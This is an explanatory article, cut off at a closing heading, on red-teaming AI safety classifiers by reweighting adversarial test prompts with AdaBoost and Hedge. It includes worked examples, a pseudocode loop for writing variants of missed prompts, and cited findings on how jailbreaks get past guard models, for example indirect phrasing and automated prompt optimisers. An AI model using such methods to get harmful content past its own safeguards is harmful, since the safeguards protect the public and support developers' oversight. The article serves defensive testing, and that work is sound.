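# Reweighting adversarial test prompts to find the jailbreaks that remain

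## What is a remaining jailbreak, and what does it mean to emphasise a prompt?

Companies that run large language models usually add a second, smaller model to stop the main one from helping with dangerous requests. This smaller model, called a safety classifier, guard model or guardrail, labels a prompt or reply as harmful or harmless, and the system blocks anything labelled harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets harmful content past the safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them before attackers find them. A remaining jailbreak is one that still works after the developers have fixed every failure they knew of.

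Testers don't have the time or money to try everything, so they can either spread their effort evenly over the prompts they have or return to the ones the classifier got wrong. Boosting, a well-studied machine learning method, takes the second approach. Its best-known form, AdaBoost, trains a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. No published study appears to have applied AdaBoost's update to a safety classifier's test prompts, so we can only infer whether it would work there from related methods, such as adaptive attacks and weighted training.

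### Where the classifier sits and how it errs

An input classifier scores the prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output classifier scores the reply before it reaches the user. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a weakness in this pairing, which is that some replies look harmless unless they are read with the prompt that produced them. Their team at the AI company Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which takes the prompt into account and scores the reply as it is written. After a block, many systems return a stock refusal, while Anthropic's model Fable 5 hands the request to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

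A classifier's error is a miss if it passes a harmful prompt as harmless (a false negative), and a false alarm if it blocks a harmless prompt (a false positive). Most classifiers produce a score, the operator picks the threshold above which the system blocks, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measures this trade-off by placing Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, in front of a small language model. Without Jev, the language model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful and refused 3 of 250 harmless ones. When Jev blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or higher, harmful prompts answered fell to 17, but harmless prompts refused rose to 27. A more lenient set-up, which blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright and checked the replies to doubtful ones, answered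 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 harmless ones.

A count of misses means little without the false-alarm rate. Some developers deliberately accept many false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

A test prompt has a label before any classifier scores it, and the label usually comes with the dataset. The same label can mean different things in different datasets. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) pooled prompts from four public sources and kept their original labels. In one source, "malicious" meant a harmful instruction; in two others, it meant a prompt injection, which is an attempt to override a model's existing instructions. When testers write new prompts,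 experts can label them by hand.

A harmful prompt does not always produce a harmful reply. Mishra's team had seven openly available models answer about 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labelled malicious. Only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, concludes that a classifier's miss matters only where the main model would have answered. That is right for estimating harm to the public, but a little too strict for testing the classifier itself, because the operator may later pair it with a different main model.

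A person or a model also has to judge whether each reply is harmful. People are slow, so most published figures rely on models. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful, can therefore change a lot with the choice of judge, even when the system under test stays the same. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the replies that people called harmful, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

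Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Cunningham's team used a more demanding test for their own classifiers. A model lists criteria for each dangerous question, and a reply counts as harmful only if it meets at least half as many of those criteria as a reply from a model without safeguards does.

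### A thousand prompts, twenty of them passed

Suppose testers have a prompt pool (a fixed collection of labelled prompts) containing 1,000 prompts, all labelled harmful. They run each prompt once through an input classifier, which blocks 980 and passes 20.

The numbers are invented but typical. In the Jev experiment, 17 of 720 prompts (2.4%) were answered, and in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two widely used guard models each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. The pool contains no harmless prompts, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

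The 20 prompts are apparent misses, meaning they are labelled harmful but the classifier passed them. The testers can determine whether each label is correct only by reading the prompt.

Now suppose the developers retrain the classifier until it blocks all 20. The pool then contains no misses and is no longer informative about what is left, because any remaining jailbreak must be a prompt outside it. Something like this happened in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on routine programming work. The 99% figure doesn't estimate how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody had reported.

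Cunningham's team kept searching for jailbreaks after their repairs, which fewer teams do. People paid to attack the older pair of classifiers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries. A weakness counted as high-risk if a single attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers found 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, and 5 in 569,000 against a two-stage successor that uses less compute. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal attacks on the successor. The repairs had roughly halved the rate of discovery, but some weaknesses remained.

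Some remaining jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole domain. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal varies. Cunningham and colleagues require it to work on a majority of the target questions, while the research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires more than three quarters.

### Three things that "emphasis" can mean

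Each prompt in the pool has a weight, which is its share of the available effort, and the weights sum to one. Under even testing, every prompt has weight 1/1,000, and the 20 apparent misses together get 2% of the effort. Emphasising a prompt means raising its weight. The effect depends on the kind of effort, and people use "emphasise" for retesting a prompt, using it as a seed, and giving it more weight in training.

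Many classifiers are deterministic, which means that the same prompt always gets the same score. Retesting prompts on such a classifier finds nothing new, however the testers weight them. If they send each of the 20 prompts through it 50 more times, they use another 1,000 calls, as many as in the whole first round, and get 1,000 passes they could have predicted.

The argument fails if the classifier's verdict involves chance. A prompt that passes with probability *p* on each try will pass at least once in *n* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.1, ten tries give a 65% chance of this. Such randomness is common in the main models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful prompts on four models under 20 sampling settings each and found that the outcome changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even with random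 sampling turned off, the outcome changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of hardware effects and partly because of inconsistent judging.

Those are replies from chat models, and a classifier that computes a single score should be steadier. But some guard models generate their verdict as text, and Karne's study reports a majority vote over three runs for one of its four text guards. Running the same prompts a few times will show whether a classifier's verdicts vary. If they do, it is worth repeating the 980 prompts it blocked, since one of those might get through on another try, rather than the 20 that already got through.

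Retesting also becomes useful once the classifier has changed. After a repair, rerunning the 20 prompts shows whether the repair worked, and rerunning the 980 shows whether it broke anything.

Using a prompt as a seed means making new prompts from it. Fifty variants of each of the 20 also take 1,000 calls, but each call tests the classifier on a new prompt. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), by Maple, Yucel and colleagues, uses seeds but gives none of them extra weight. It tests eight models on 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, first unchanged and then rewritten with known techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% with the original prompts to 18.65% with the rewritten ones.

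A variant can have a much larger effect on classifiers. Karne took 647 harmful requests and had each written at three levels of explicitness with the same aim. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the most indirect ones, using the same threshold throughout. At that threshold, it flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts.

Seeding requires a check that retesting doesn't. A variant may have lost the original prompt's harmful aim, in which case passing it is not an error. Karne used two model judges to verify that the aim had survived the rewording, then had two people confirm it.

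The remaining sense of emphasis belongs to training, and it is the one closest to boosting. A developer trains a classifier by adjusting it to make a total penalty small, and can let some examples count for more in that total:

total penalty = *w*₁ × (error on example 1) + *w*₂ × (error on example 2) + …

Raising *w* for a missed prompt pushes the classifier harder towards getting that prompt right. Oversampling, which means showing it the same example several times, has much the same effect. Mishra and colleagues needed methods like these because only 3.6% of their training examples were harmful and plain training worked poorly. They compared weighted penalties, oversampling and several other schemes, and none worked best for all five of their classifiers. Their weights favoured the rare class as a whole, whereas boosting would favour individual past errors. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's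 Spear* (2026) describes something closer to boosting, in which the developers of a commercial guardrail rebalance its training data towards failures they have diagnosed.

Giving a prompt extra weight in training changes the classifier but doesn't by itself find a jailbreak. Finding one requires testing new prompts or retesting old ones after the classifier has changed, and an efficient programme would presumably alternate between the two.

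### Fixed test sets and testers who adapt

A fixed pool measures how often the classifier fails on prompts chosen in advance. An attacker's chance of success is a different quantity, because an attacker needs only one failure and can keep trying. Suppose that each variant of a blocked prompt had a 2% chance of getting through, the same rate as in the pool, and that the variants succeeded or failed independently. The chance that at least one of fifty variants got through would then be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real variants are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one will tend to block similar ones, and this lowers the chance. But an attacker who learns from each attempt will do better than 2% per attempt.

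A public test set can become a poorer guide to the remaining jailbreaks as it ages, because developers train on its prompts or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The public set included 500 harmless prompts, while nearly all of the new prompts were harmful. That difference doesn't explain the drop, because the paper's totals imply that the model also caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. Difficulty might explain some of it, since Young wrote the new prompts in a subtler style and expected them to succeed. The result shows that a model can score well on public prompts and still miss many new ones,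 but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the public prompts.

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent direct comparison of fixed and optimised prompts in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*. They put questions from two public collections to four language models, and GPT-5.1 scored each reply for danger from 0 to 1. They then used three automatic optimisers, which normally serve to improve a model's performance on legitimate tasks, to search for wording that raised the score. The most effective optimiser raised the average score for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, from 0.09 to 0.79, and the other two raised it to 0.75 and 0.48. The average rose from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

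The 0.79 is an average severity, so it does not mean that 79% of the replies were dangerous. GPT-5.1 both steered the search and graded the results, so the search could have found wording that happens to suit the judge. The human check covered 25 replies. The optimisers also rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), which ordinary users of a chat product normally cannot do, and the set-up had no safety classifier. Despite these limits, a tester who had stopped at the fixed run would have recorded Qwen 3 8B as close to safe on these questions.

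Adaptive testing also finds only the jailbreaks its methods can reach. In 2026, FAR.AI's team ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". For some of the models it tested, adding skilled people who could learn from what had worked increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

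## How does boosting reweight prompts, and what does its guarantee promise?

AdaBoost is a rule for calculating how much extra weight to give each past error. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, designed it to train a series of classifiers that then vote. Each classifier may do only slightly better than guessing, yet the vote can be far more accurate than any of them. The weights are a by-product, but testers have more use for them than for the vote because they build up on the examples that the classifiers keep getting wrong.

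### One update by hand

One round of AdaBoost takes four steps. The formulas follow Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*:

1. Train a classifier on the pool with its current weights, then add up the weights of the prompts it gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error, *e*.
2. Give the classifier a vote, *a* = ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*). A small error earns a large vote, and an error of one half, which is no better than a coin, earns none.
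3. Multiply the weight of every prompt it got wrong by exp(*a*), and divide the weight of every prompt it got right by the same number.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, which always comes to 2√(*e*(1 − *e*)), so that they sum to one again.

Some training methods can't take weights directly. They can instead train on prompts sampled from the pool, where each prompt's weight is its chance of being drawn.

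In the earlier pool of 1,000 harmful prompts, the classifier let 20 through. Every weight starts at 0.001, so *e* = 0.02. This makes (1 − *e*)/*e* = 49, and *a* is half the logarithm of 49, or about 1.95. Since exp(*a*) is exactly 7, each miss rises from 0.001 to 0.007 and each blocked prompt falls to about 0.00014. The 20 misses now total 0.14, and so do the 980 blocked prompts. Dividing every weight by 0.28, so that the weights sum to 1, leaves 0.025 on each miss and about 0.0005 on each blocked prompt, which raises the misses' share of the total weight from 2% to half.

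The even split doesn't depend on these numbers. Before the last step, the errors total *e* × √((1 − *e*)/*e*) and the correct answers total (1 − *e*) × √(*e*/(1 − *e*)), and both simplify to √(*e*(1 − *e*)). The errors therefore share half the weight after the update, however many there are. Two errors would get 0.25 each, and 200 would get 0.0025 each.

### Why the classifier has to change

Suppose the testers can't retrain anything, so they run a second round on the deployed classifier. It misses the same 20 prompts, whose weights now sum to one half, so its weighted error is one half and its vote is zero. Step 3 then multiplies and divides by exp(0), which is 1, so the weights don't change in this round or any later one. Freund and Schapire note in a footnote that, for a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, the update "exactly removes the advantage of the last hypothesis", where "hypothesis"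 means a classifier.

When applied literally to tests of a fixed classifier, AdaBoost reweights the pool once and then stops. Testers could get the same result by spending half their budget on the known misses and half on everything else.

To continue, the procedure needs a new classifier trained on the new weights. Suppose this second classifier blocks 15 of the 20 prompts the first one missed but misses 100 that the first one blocked. It misses 105 prompts in total, compared with 20 for the first, but its weighted error is only about 0.18 because the 100 new misses have so little weight. It therefore gets a vote of about 0.77. After the second update, the five prompts that both classifiers missed have a weight of 0.071 each, which together is more than a third of the total weight in a pool of 1,000.

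Combining only two classifiers does not improve on the first alone. The first classifier's vote has a weight of 1.95, which outweighs the second's whenever they disagree, so the pair still misses the original 20 prompts. Later classifiers need enough combined weight to outvote the first on those prompts without outvoting it where it was right.

Boosting also needs harmless prompts in the pool, since otherwise training could produce a filter that blocks everything. AdaBoost then raises the weight of false alarms as well as misses. If a pool of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts produces 20 misses and 60 false alarms, the 80 errors together get half the total weight after reweighting, and the misses get only an eighth.

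Real detectors' errors can be more lopsided than that. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) retrains a detector of malicious prompts over several rounds. It reports that the starting detector correctly classified 70.4% of benign prompts and 92.8% to 97.6% of attacks, depending on the category. In a pool split evenly between benign prompts and attacks, at least four-fifths of that detector's errors would be false alarms, and AdaBoost's first update would put at most a tenth of the total weight on misses. Developers who care more about misses can give harmful prompts larger starting weights, since the algorithm accepts any starting distribution.

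### A rule that keeps moving

Freund and Schapire derived AdaBoost from a rule called Hedge, which does not stall on a frozen classifier. Hedge divides a budget among options over many rounds. They illustrate this with a gambler who lets his friends place his bets and splits his money among them according to how well each has been doing. After each round, Hedge multiplies each option's weight by β raised to the power of that option's loss, where β is fixed and both β and the loss lie between 0 and 1.

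Hedge can be used on a prompt pool by treating each prompt as an option, with a loss of 1 if the classifier blocks it and 0 if the classifier passes it. Setting β to one half then halves the weight of every blocked prompt in each round. After normalising, this is the same as doubling the weight of every miss. After *k* rounds on a frozen classifier, the 20 misses have 20 × 2ᵏ / (20 × 2ᵏ + 980) of the total weight.

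| Rounds completed | Weight on the 20 misses under AdaBoost | Weight on the 20 misses under doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |

AdaBoost sets its reweighting factor from the classifier's error, so the share of weight on misclassified prompts jumps to one half and stays there. Hedge uses a factor fixed in advance, so that share rises slowly at first, then passes one half and can keep rising toward 100%.

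Hedge is also guaranteed, over many rounds, to have an average loss close to that of the best single option in hindsight. The worst-case gap shrinks in proportion to √(ln *N* / *T*) for *N* options and *T* rounds. In this example, a tester who draws one prompt per round from the doubling weights should expect to draw a blocked prompt only about six times in total, however long the testing goes on, while all the other draws get through. Freund and Schapire's bound caps this expected number of blocked draws at just under eight.

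But all of those misses are among the 20 the testers already had, and Hedge's loss counts a repeat of a known failure the same as a new one. Hedge would be more useful if the options could keep producing something new, for example if each were a seed prompt or an attack family and the loss depended on new failures.

### The training guarantee and its assumption

AdaBoost's guarantee is about the vote. Write *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for the weighted errors of the successive classifiers. Freund and Schapire proved that, after *T* rounds, the share of the pool that the weighted vote gets wrong is at most

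2√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)) × 2√(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)) × … × 2√(*e*ₜ(1 − *e*ₜ)), with *t* = *T*.

Each factor is below 1 unless the classifier's weighted error is exactly ½, the same as random guessing. If every classifier's weighted error is at most ½ − γ for some fixed γ > 0, the product is at most exp(−2γ²*T*), so the error bound falls exponentially with the number of rounds *T*.

The bound is loose at first. In the example, it is 0.28 after one round, when the true error is 0.02. It becomes useful later, because the error on 1,000 equally important prompts can only be a multiple of 1/1,000, so once the bound drops below 1/1,000, the vote must be right on every prompt. Reaching that point takes 26 more classifiers after the first if each has a weighted error of 0.2, 65 if each has 0.3, and 277 if each has 0.4. Halving γ, the edge over guessing, roughly quadruples the number of rounds, which matches the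 1/γ² in the round count that *QuantumBoost* (2025) gives when it restates the result. Hedge can also serve as a boosting algorithm, with β set to 1 − γ, but its bound is exp(−γ²*T*/2), so it needs four times as many rounds to reach the same bound, and the developer has to know γ beforehand.

Boosting's guarantee holds only if the training method keeps finding classifiers that do better than random guessing. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, define a γ-weak learner as a method that returns a classifier with a weighted error of at most ½ − γ for *any* distribution of weights over the examples. The weak-learning assumption is that the developer has such a method.

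Doing slightly better than guessing is hard when the classifier must do it for any distribution of weights. One possible distribution puts half the weight on a harmful prompt and half on a harmless one that the classifier can't tell apart from it. Whatever the classifier answers, it gets exactly one of the two wrong, so its weighted error is one half. A pool merged from several datasets can contain the same request under both labels, in which case no classifier can meet the requirement. AdaBoost's updates also tend to produce difficult distributions. Freund and Schapire expected errors to rise as the weights moved further from where they started. If the edge shrinks towards zero, the guarantee's bound stops falling.

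The guarantee also covers only the combined vote of all the classifiers, whereas updates to guard models often replace the old version. The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* went through six rounds of such updates, from version 0 to version 6. Because the old versions no longer vote, AdaBoost's bound doesn't apply, and a repair in one round may undo an earlier one. An obvious reason to replace models rather than combine their votes is the computation required. That guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and few operators would want to run 277 of those on every prompt.

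### A game between prompts and classifiers

Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper also explains why weak learning is enough, using a game between two players. The game is played on a table with one row for each classifier that the training method could produce and one column for each prompt. An entry is 1 if the classifier gets the prompt wrong and 0 if it gets it right. One player picks a row and wants a 0, while the other picks a column and wants a 1. Either player may choose at random, and the column player's probabilities are a set of weights on the prompts.

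Suppose there are three classifiers and three prompts, and each classifier gets a different prompt wrong. A tester who knows which classifier is in use can pick the prompt it fails on and win every time. A tester who must commit before the classifier is chosen does best by weighting the prompts equally, which produces an error a third of the time whichever classifier is used. The defender can also limit the error rate to a third by picking a classifier at random. A majority vote of the three does better, getting every prompt right, because two of the classifiers are right on each one.

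John von Neumann's minmax theorem extends the first part of this to every such table. The highest error rate the prompt player can force by committing to a set of weights equals the lowest the classifier player can guarantee by committing to a random mix of classifiers. Under the weak-learning assumption, some classifier has an error of at most ½ − γ for any weights on the prompts, so the prompt player can't force more than that. By the theorem, there is then a single mix in which the classifiers that are wrong on any given prompt make up at most ½ − γ of the mix. A vote with those proportions gets every prompt right, because the wrong classifiers always have less than half the vote. The weak-learning assumption is equivalent to the existence of one vote that is perfect on the pool.

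Repeated play can find that vote. If one player updates by a multiplicative rule like Hedge's and the other always makes its best reply, each player's average choice over many rounds approaches its best strategy. The average weights on the prompts therefore approach the mix of prompts in the pool that is hardest for the whole collection of classifiers. The weights from the last round may not be close to that mix.

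The game is much simpler for a tester of a deployed classifier. Because the classifier is fixed, the table has only one row, and the tester can win every time by putting all the weight on known misses. The doubling rule in the example was moving toward this strategy. A mix of prompts can be hard in the more interesting sense only if the other player can still choose among classifiers.

Some recent work on language models uses the same framework but lets both players learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats red teaming, or attacking a system to test it, as a game in which an attacker model writes prompts, a defender model replies, and a third model scores the replies. It proves that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply is safe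 on every prompt. Like the block-everything classifier, the defender could always refuse, which is safe on any prompt, so the equilibrium can't be worse than that. The proof covers only the equilibrium, and a finished training run doesn't show that the models reached it.

### Hard-core sets

In the same game, if the weak-learning assumption fails, some weighting of the prompts must defeat every available classifier. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo proved a much stronger result of this kind for circuits, which are programs measured by the number of elementary logical operations they contain.

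A labelling task is mildly hard if every circuit up to a certain size gets at least 1% of inputs wrong. Each circuit might fail on a different 1%, but Impagliazzo showed that there is one fixed set of inputs, called a hard-core set, on which all much smaller circuits do poorly. The set makes up a substantial share of all inputs, and every circuit up to about γ² times the original size is right on at most ½ + γ of it. For γ = 0.1, circuits around a hundredth of the original size (up to a constant) are right on at most 60% of the set. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* that this loss of size is unavoidable.

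Klivans and Servedio showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that Impagliazzo's construction is a boosting algorithm. The proof assumes there is no hard-core set, so on every large set of inputs some small circuit does noticeably better than random guessing. The construction collects such circuits one at a time, each time moving weight towards inputs that the earlier ones got wrong, and takes their majority vote. The vote is within the original size limit and right on more than 99% of inputs, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that no circuit of that size is so accurate.

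Boosting a safety classifier can therefore be informative for a developer even when it fails. Either the vote ends up right on nearly the whole pool, or boosting reaches a weighting on which the training method can't find a classifier that beats chance. That weighting points to prompts that this kind of classifier can't classify correctly, provided that the labels are right and the weight isn't concentrated on a handful of prompts, neither of which AdaBoost ensures.

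The 20 misses in the example are not a hard-core set, because they are one classifier's errors and another classifier of the same size might block all of them. A hard-core set can't consist of harmful prompts alone, because a circuit that blocks everything would be right on all of it. It has to contain harmful and harmless inputs in nearly equal amounts, so similar that small circuits can't separate them. A mix of dangerous questions in professional language and the genuine professional questions they imitate might come close. The theorem shows that such sets exist but doesn't identify their members, and it covers all possible inputs, including ones nobody would type.

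### The guarantee ends where the pool ends

The training guarantee implies little about how well a classifier will block new attacks. A classifier that stores the 1,000 harmful prompts word for word and blocks only exact matches would have zero error on the pool, which is the best AdaBoost could achieve. Yet any of those prompts would get past it with a full stop added.

Freund and Schapire's bound covers only errors on the given examples, and they offer a separate argument for errors on new ones. That argument applies if the combined classifier is simple enough for the amount of data. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If the individual classifiers come from a class with VC dimension *d*, the dimension for votes of *T* of them is at most 2(*d* + 1)(*T* + 1) log₂(e(*T* + 1)), where e here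 is the base of natural logarithms.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful for a safety classifier. With *d* = 10 and 20 rounds, the formula gives about 2,700. For a pool of 1,000 prompts, the accompanying bound then allows a gap of more than 1 between the error on the pool and the error on new prompts. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound excludes nothing. Guard models are also far more complex than a class with *d* = 10. Even Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one of the small ones, has 86 million parameters. A boosted guard might still do well on new prompts, but this theory gives no reason to expect it.

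The argument also assumes that the pool and the future prompts are random draws from the same distribution, so a much larger pool wouldn't solve the problem. Ordinary traffic may come close to meeting this assumption for a while, but attackers' prompts don't, because attackers choose them after the classifier is in place and keep those that work. All ten guard models that Young tested did worse on the newly written prompts, even though those prompts weren't adapted to the model under test.

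AdaBoost and Hedge can't find jailbreaks outside the prompt pool, because they only move weight around within a fixed list. A prompt outside the pool starts with a weight of zero, and multiplying that weight by any factor leaves it at zero. At most, whoever writes new prompts can use the weights to decide where to start.

### Where boosting weights already appear

Published work related to safety testing has used only parts of this procedure. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the closest title but uses prompts for a different purpose. Its prompts are short texts that help a model sort images into classes. They serve as the weak classifiers, and boosting assigns weights to the training examples.

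*Adaptive Discovery of Interpretable Audio Attributes with Multimodal LLMs for Low-Resource Classification* (2026) has a more useful structure, running AdaBoost with a language model inside the loop to classify sounds. In each round, the weights serve as probabilities for picking recordings that the current vote gets wrong, the language model proposes new yes-or-no questions about the recordings, and a new classifier trains on the answers. If the recordings were missed prompts and the language model wrote variants instead of questions, this would be close to what a red team needs. The study doesn't test that substitution, and sounds don't change in response to a classifier as attackers' prompts can.

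*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the defence whose weighting is most similar to Hedge's. It weights adversarial examples by an exponential of the model's current loss, but uses those weights to train a language model rather than to choose tests.

Some guard models combine votes without boosting weights. *GuardNet* (2026) takes a plain average of the probabilities from three small networks. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) fine-tunes copies of Prompt Guard 2 on separate datasets and, when a new kind of attack appears, trains another copy and adds it to the group. Like boosting, this keeps the older members in place, but the new member's training data comes from the new threat, whereas in boosting it would depend on what the existing group still gets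 wrong.

*Active Attacks* (2025) comes closest to meeting AdaBoost's requirement of a new classifier in every round. After each round of automated attacks on a language model, the researchers fine-tune the model so that the attacks that just succeeded stop earning a reward, and the attack generator has to find different ones. They keep only the latest model, so there is no vote and AdaBoost's bound doesn't apply. But their generator writes its own prompts, so it can find failures that no existing pool of prompts would reveal.

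## How can weights on known misses lead to new jailbreaks?

Boosting weights can lead to new jailbreaks if testers use them to choose which prompts to vary. Each prompt's weight becomes its chance of being the next seed, and the testers adjust the weights according to which variants succeed as jailbreaks.

### The test loop

```
give every prompt in the pool a starting weight
repeat until the budget runs out:
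    one time in ten, draw a seed evenly from the whole pool
    otherwise, draw a seed by weight
    write a variant of the seed
    run the variant through the safety classifier
    if the classifier passes it and the judge confirms it is harmful:
        record a new miss
        add the variant to the pool
        raise the seed's weight
    otherwise:
        lower the seed's weight
    divide all weights by their total
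```

A person or a language model can write the variant, for example by rewording the seed. The judge only checks variants that the classifier passes, which saves money when the classifier blocks most of them. But a judge's mistakes do more damage here than in a one-off test, because accepting a variant that has lost its harmful aim raises the seed's weight and directs later tests to the same seed.

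The one-in-ten rule gives every seed a minimum chance of being drawn. Without it, halving a seed's weight after each blocked variant would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value after ten blocked variants, and the testers would hardly ever return to that seed. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, the rule guarantees each seed at least a 1 in 10,000 chance per draw. Over 200 tests, that guarantees only about a 2% chance of being drawn, so on a small budget the rule spreads some tests across the whole pool but doesn't ensure that any particular prompt is tested.

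### Why failures have to cluster

The loop saves effort only if a variant of a missed prompt is more likely to get through than a variant of a blocked one. Fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs, relies on a similar assumption. In *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023) say their fuzzing tool relies on the assumption that inputs that have led to new program behaviour are more likely to do so again.

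Suppose variants of the 20 missed prompts in the example pool get through 10% of the time, and variants of the 980 blocked prompts 0.5% of the time. If the testers spread 200 tests evenly across the pool, 4 go to the misses and 196 to the rest, and they should expect 4 × 0.10 + 196 × 0.005 = 1.38 successes. AdaBoost's first update would put half the weight on the misses, so each group would get 100 tests. The testers should then expect 100 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.005 = 10.5 successes, more than seven times as many.

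This advantage shrinks as the two rates get closer and disappears when they are equal. If variants of missed prompts got through only 1% of the time, the weighted tests would produce 1.5 successes and the even tests 1.02.

The evidence that safety classifiers' failures cluster is indirect. Karne found that Llama Guard 3 missed indirect requests far more often than blunt ones, which suggests that misses share a style. If so, a variant that keeps the style should often get through too. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) attacked 11 defended image classifiers from many random starting points and recorded which starts succeeded. The successful starts tended to push a model's output scores in particular directions, which differed from model to model, though the researchers expected no pattern in the pixels. If language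 classifiers behave similarly, two prompts that look unrelated to a reader could exploit the same weakness.

Neither result shows how large the gap is for a given classifier. A tester can find out with relatively few attempts by using the half-and-half split, which sends 100 variants to each group. At the rates in the example, about ten would succeed in one group and one or none in the other.

### Counting attack families

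The 10.5 successes may nearly all come from one weakness. Suppose that the 20 misses belong to a single attack family, the blocked prompts belong to many others, and a variant always stays in its seed's family. The ten successes from missed seeds then belong to a family the testers already knew, and only successes from blocked seeds can reveal a new one. Weighting finds far more successes overall, but it is expected to produce only 0.5 from blocked seeds, about half the 0.98 expected from testing all seeds equally.

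The ranking changes again if some variants cross into a new family. Suppose that one in ten of the successful variants of missed prompts does so:

| Use of the 200 tests | Expected successes | New families if variants never cross | New families if one in ten crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half on the misses | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All on the misses | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |

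The table counts every success outside the known family as a separate family, which slightly overcounts new families. On these numbers, the half-and-half split finds more new families than testing evenly does if more than 5% of the successful variants of missed prompts fall outside the known family.

How often variations on a known miss cross into a new family of jailbreaks depends on how much they change the original prompt. Light rewording will probably keep most of the original's success rate but rarely leave its family. A larger change leaves the family more often but may lose the advantage of starting from a miss. The number of crossings also depends on how the testers separate one family from another, so they should decide this before they see the results.

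### Returning to known misses

Testers should adjust the weights after a success according to what they want to learn. If they want to know how wide a known gap is, they should return to it. If they want to find as many different gaps as possible, they should move away from those already found. If they want to know what share of harmful requests can get through by any available technique, they should stop testing each request once one technique works and use the remaining budget on requests that have not yet gotten through.

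AdaBoost and Hedge both return to known misses. So did an early fuzzing scheduler, which decided how much effort to give a seed based on whether it had already crashed the program. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, object that this biases the search towards errors the testers already know about. Some later schedulers still learn from past successes but define success differently. The scheduler built by Luo and colleagues, for example, rewards a seed when its variants produce new behaviour in the program.

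The bias towards known errors is useful just after developers repair a safety classifier. They then need to know whether they have fixed the weakness or only trained the classifier to recognise the 20 prompts, and the obvious test is to try variants of those prompts.

### Moving away from what is already found

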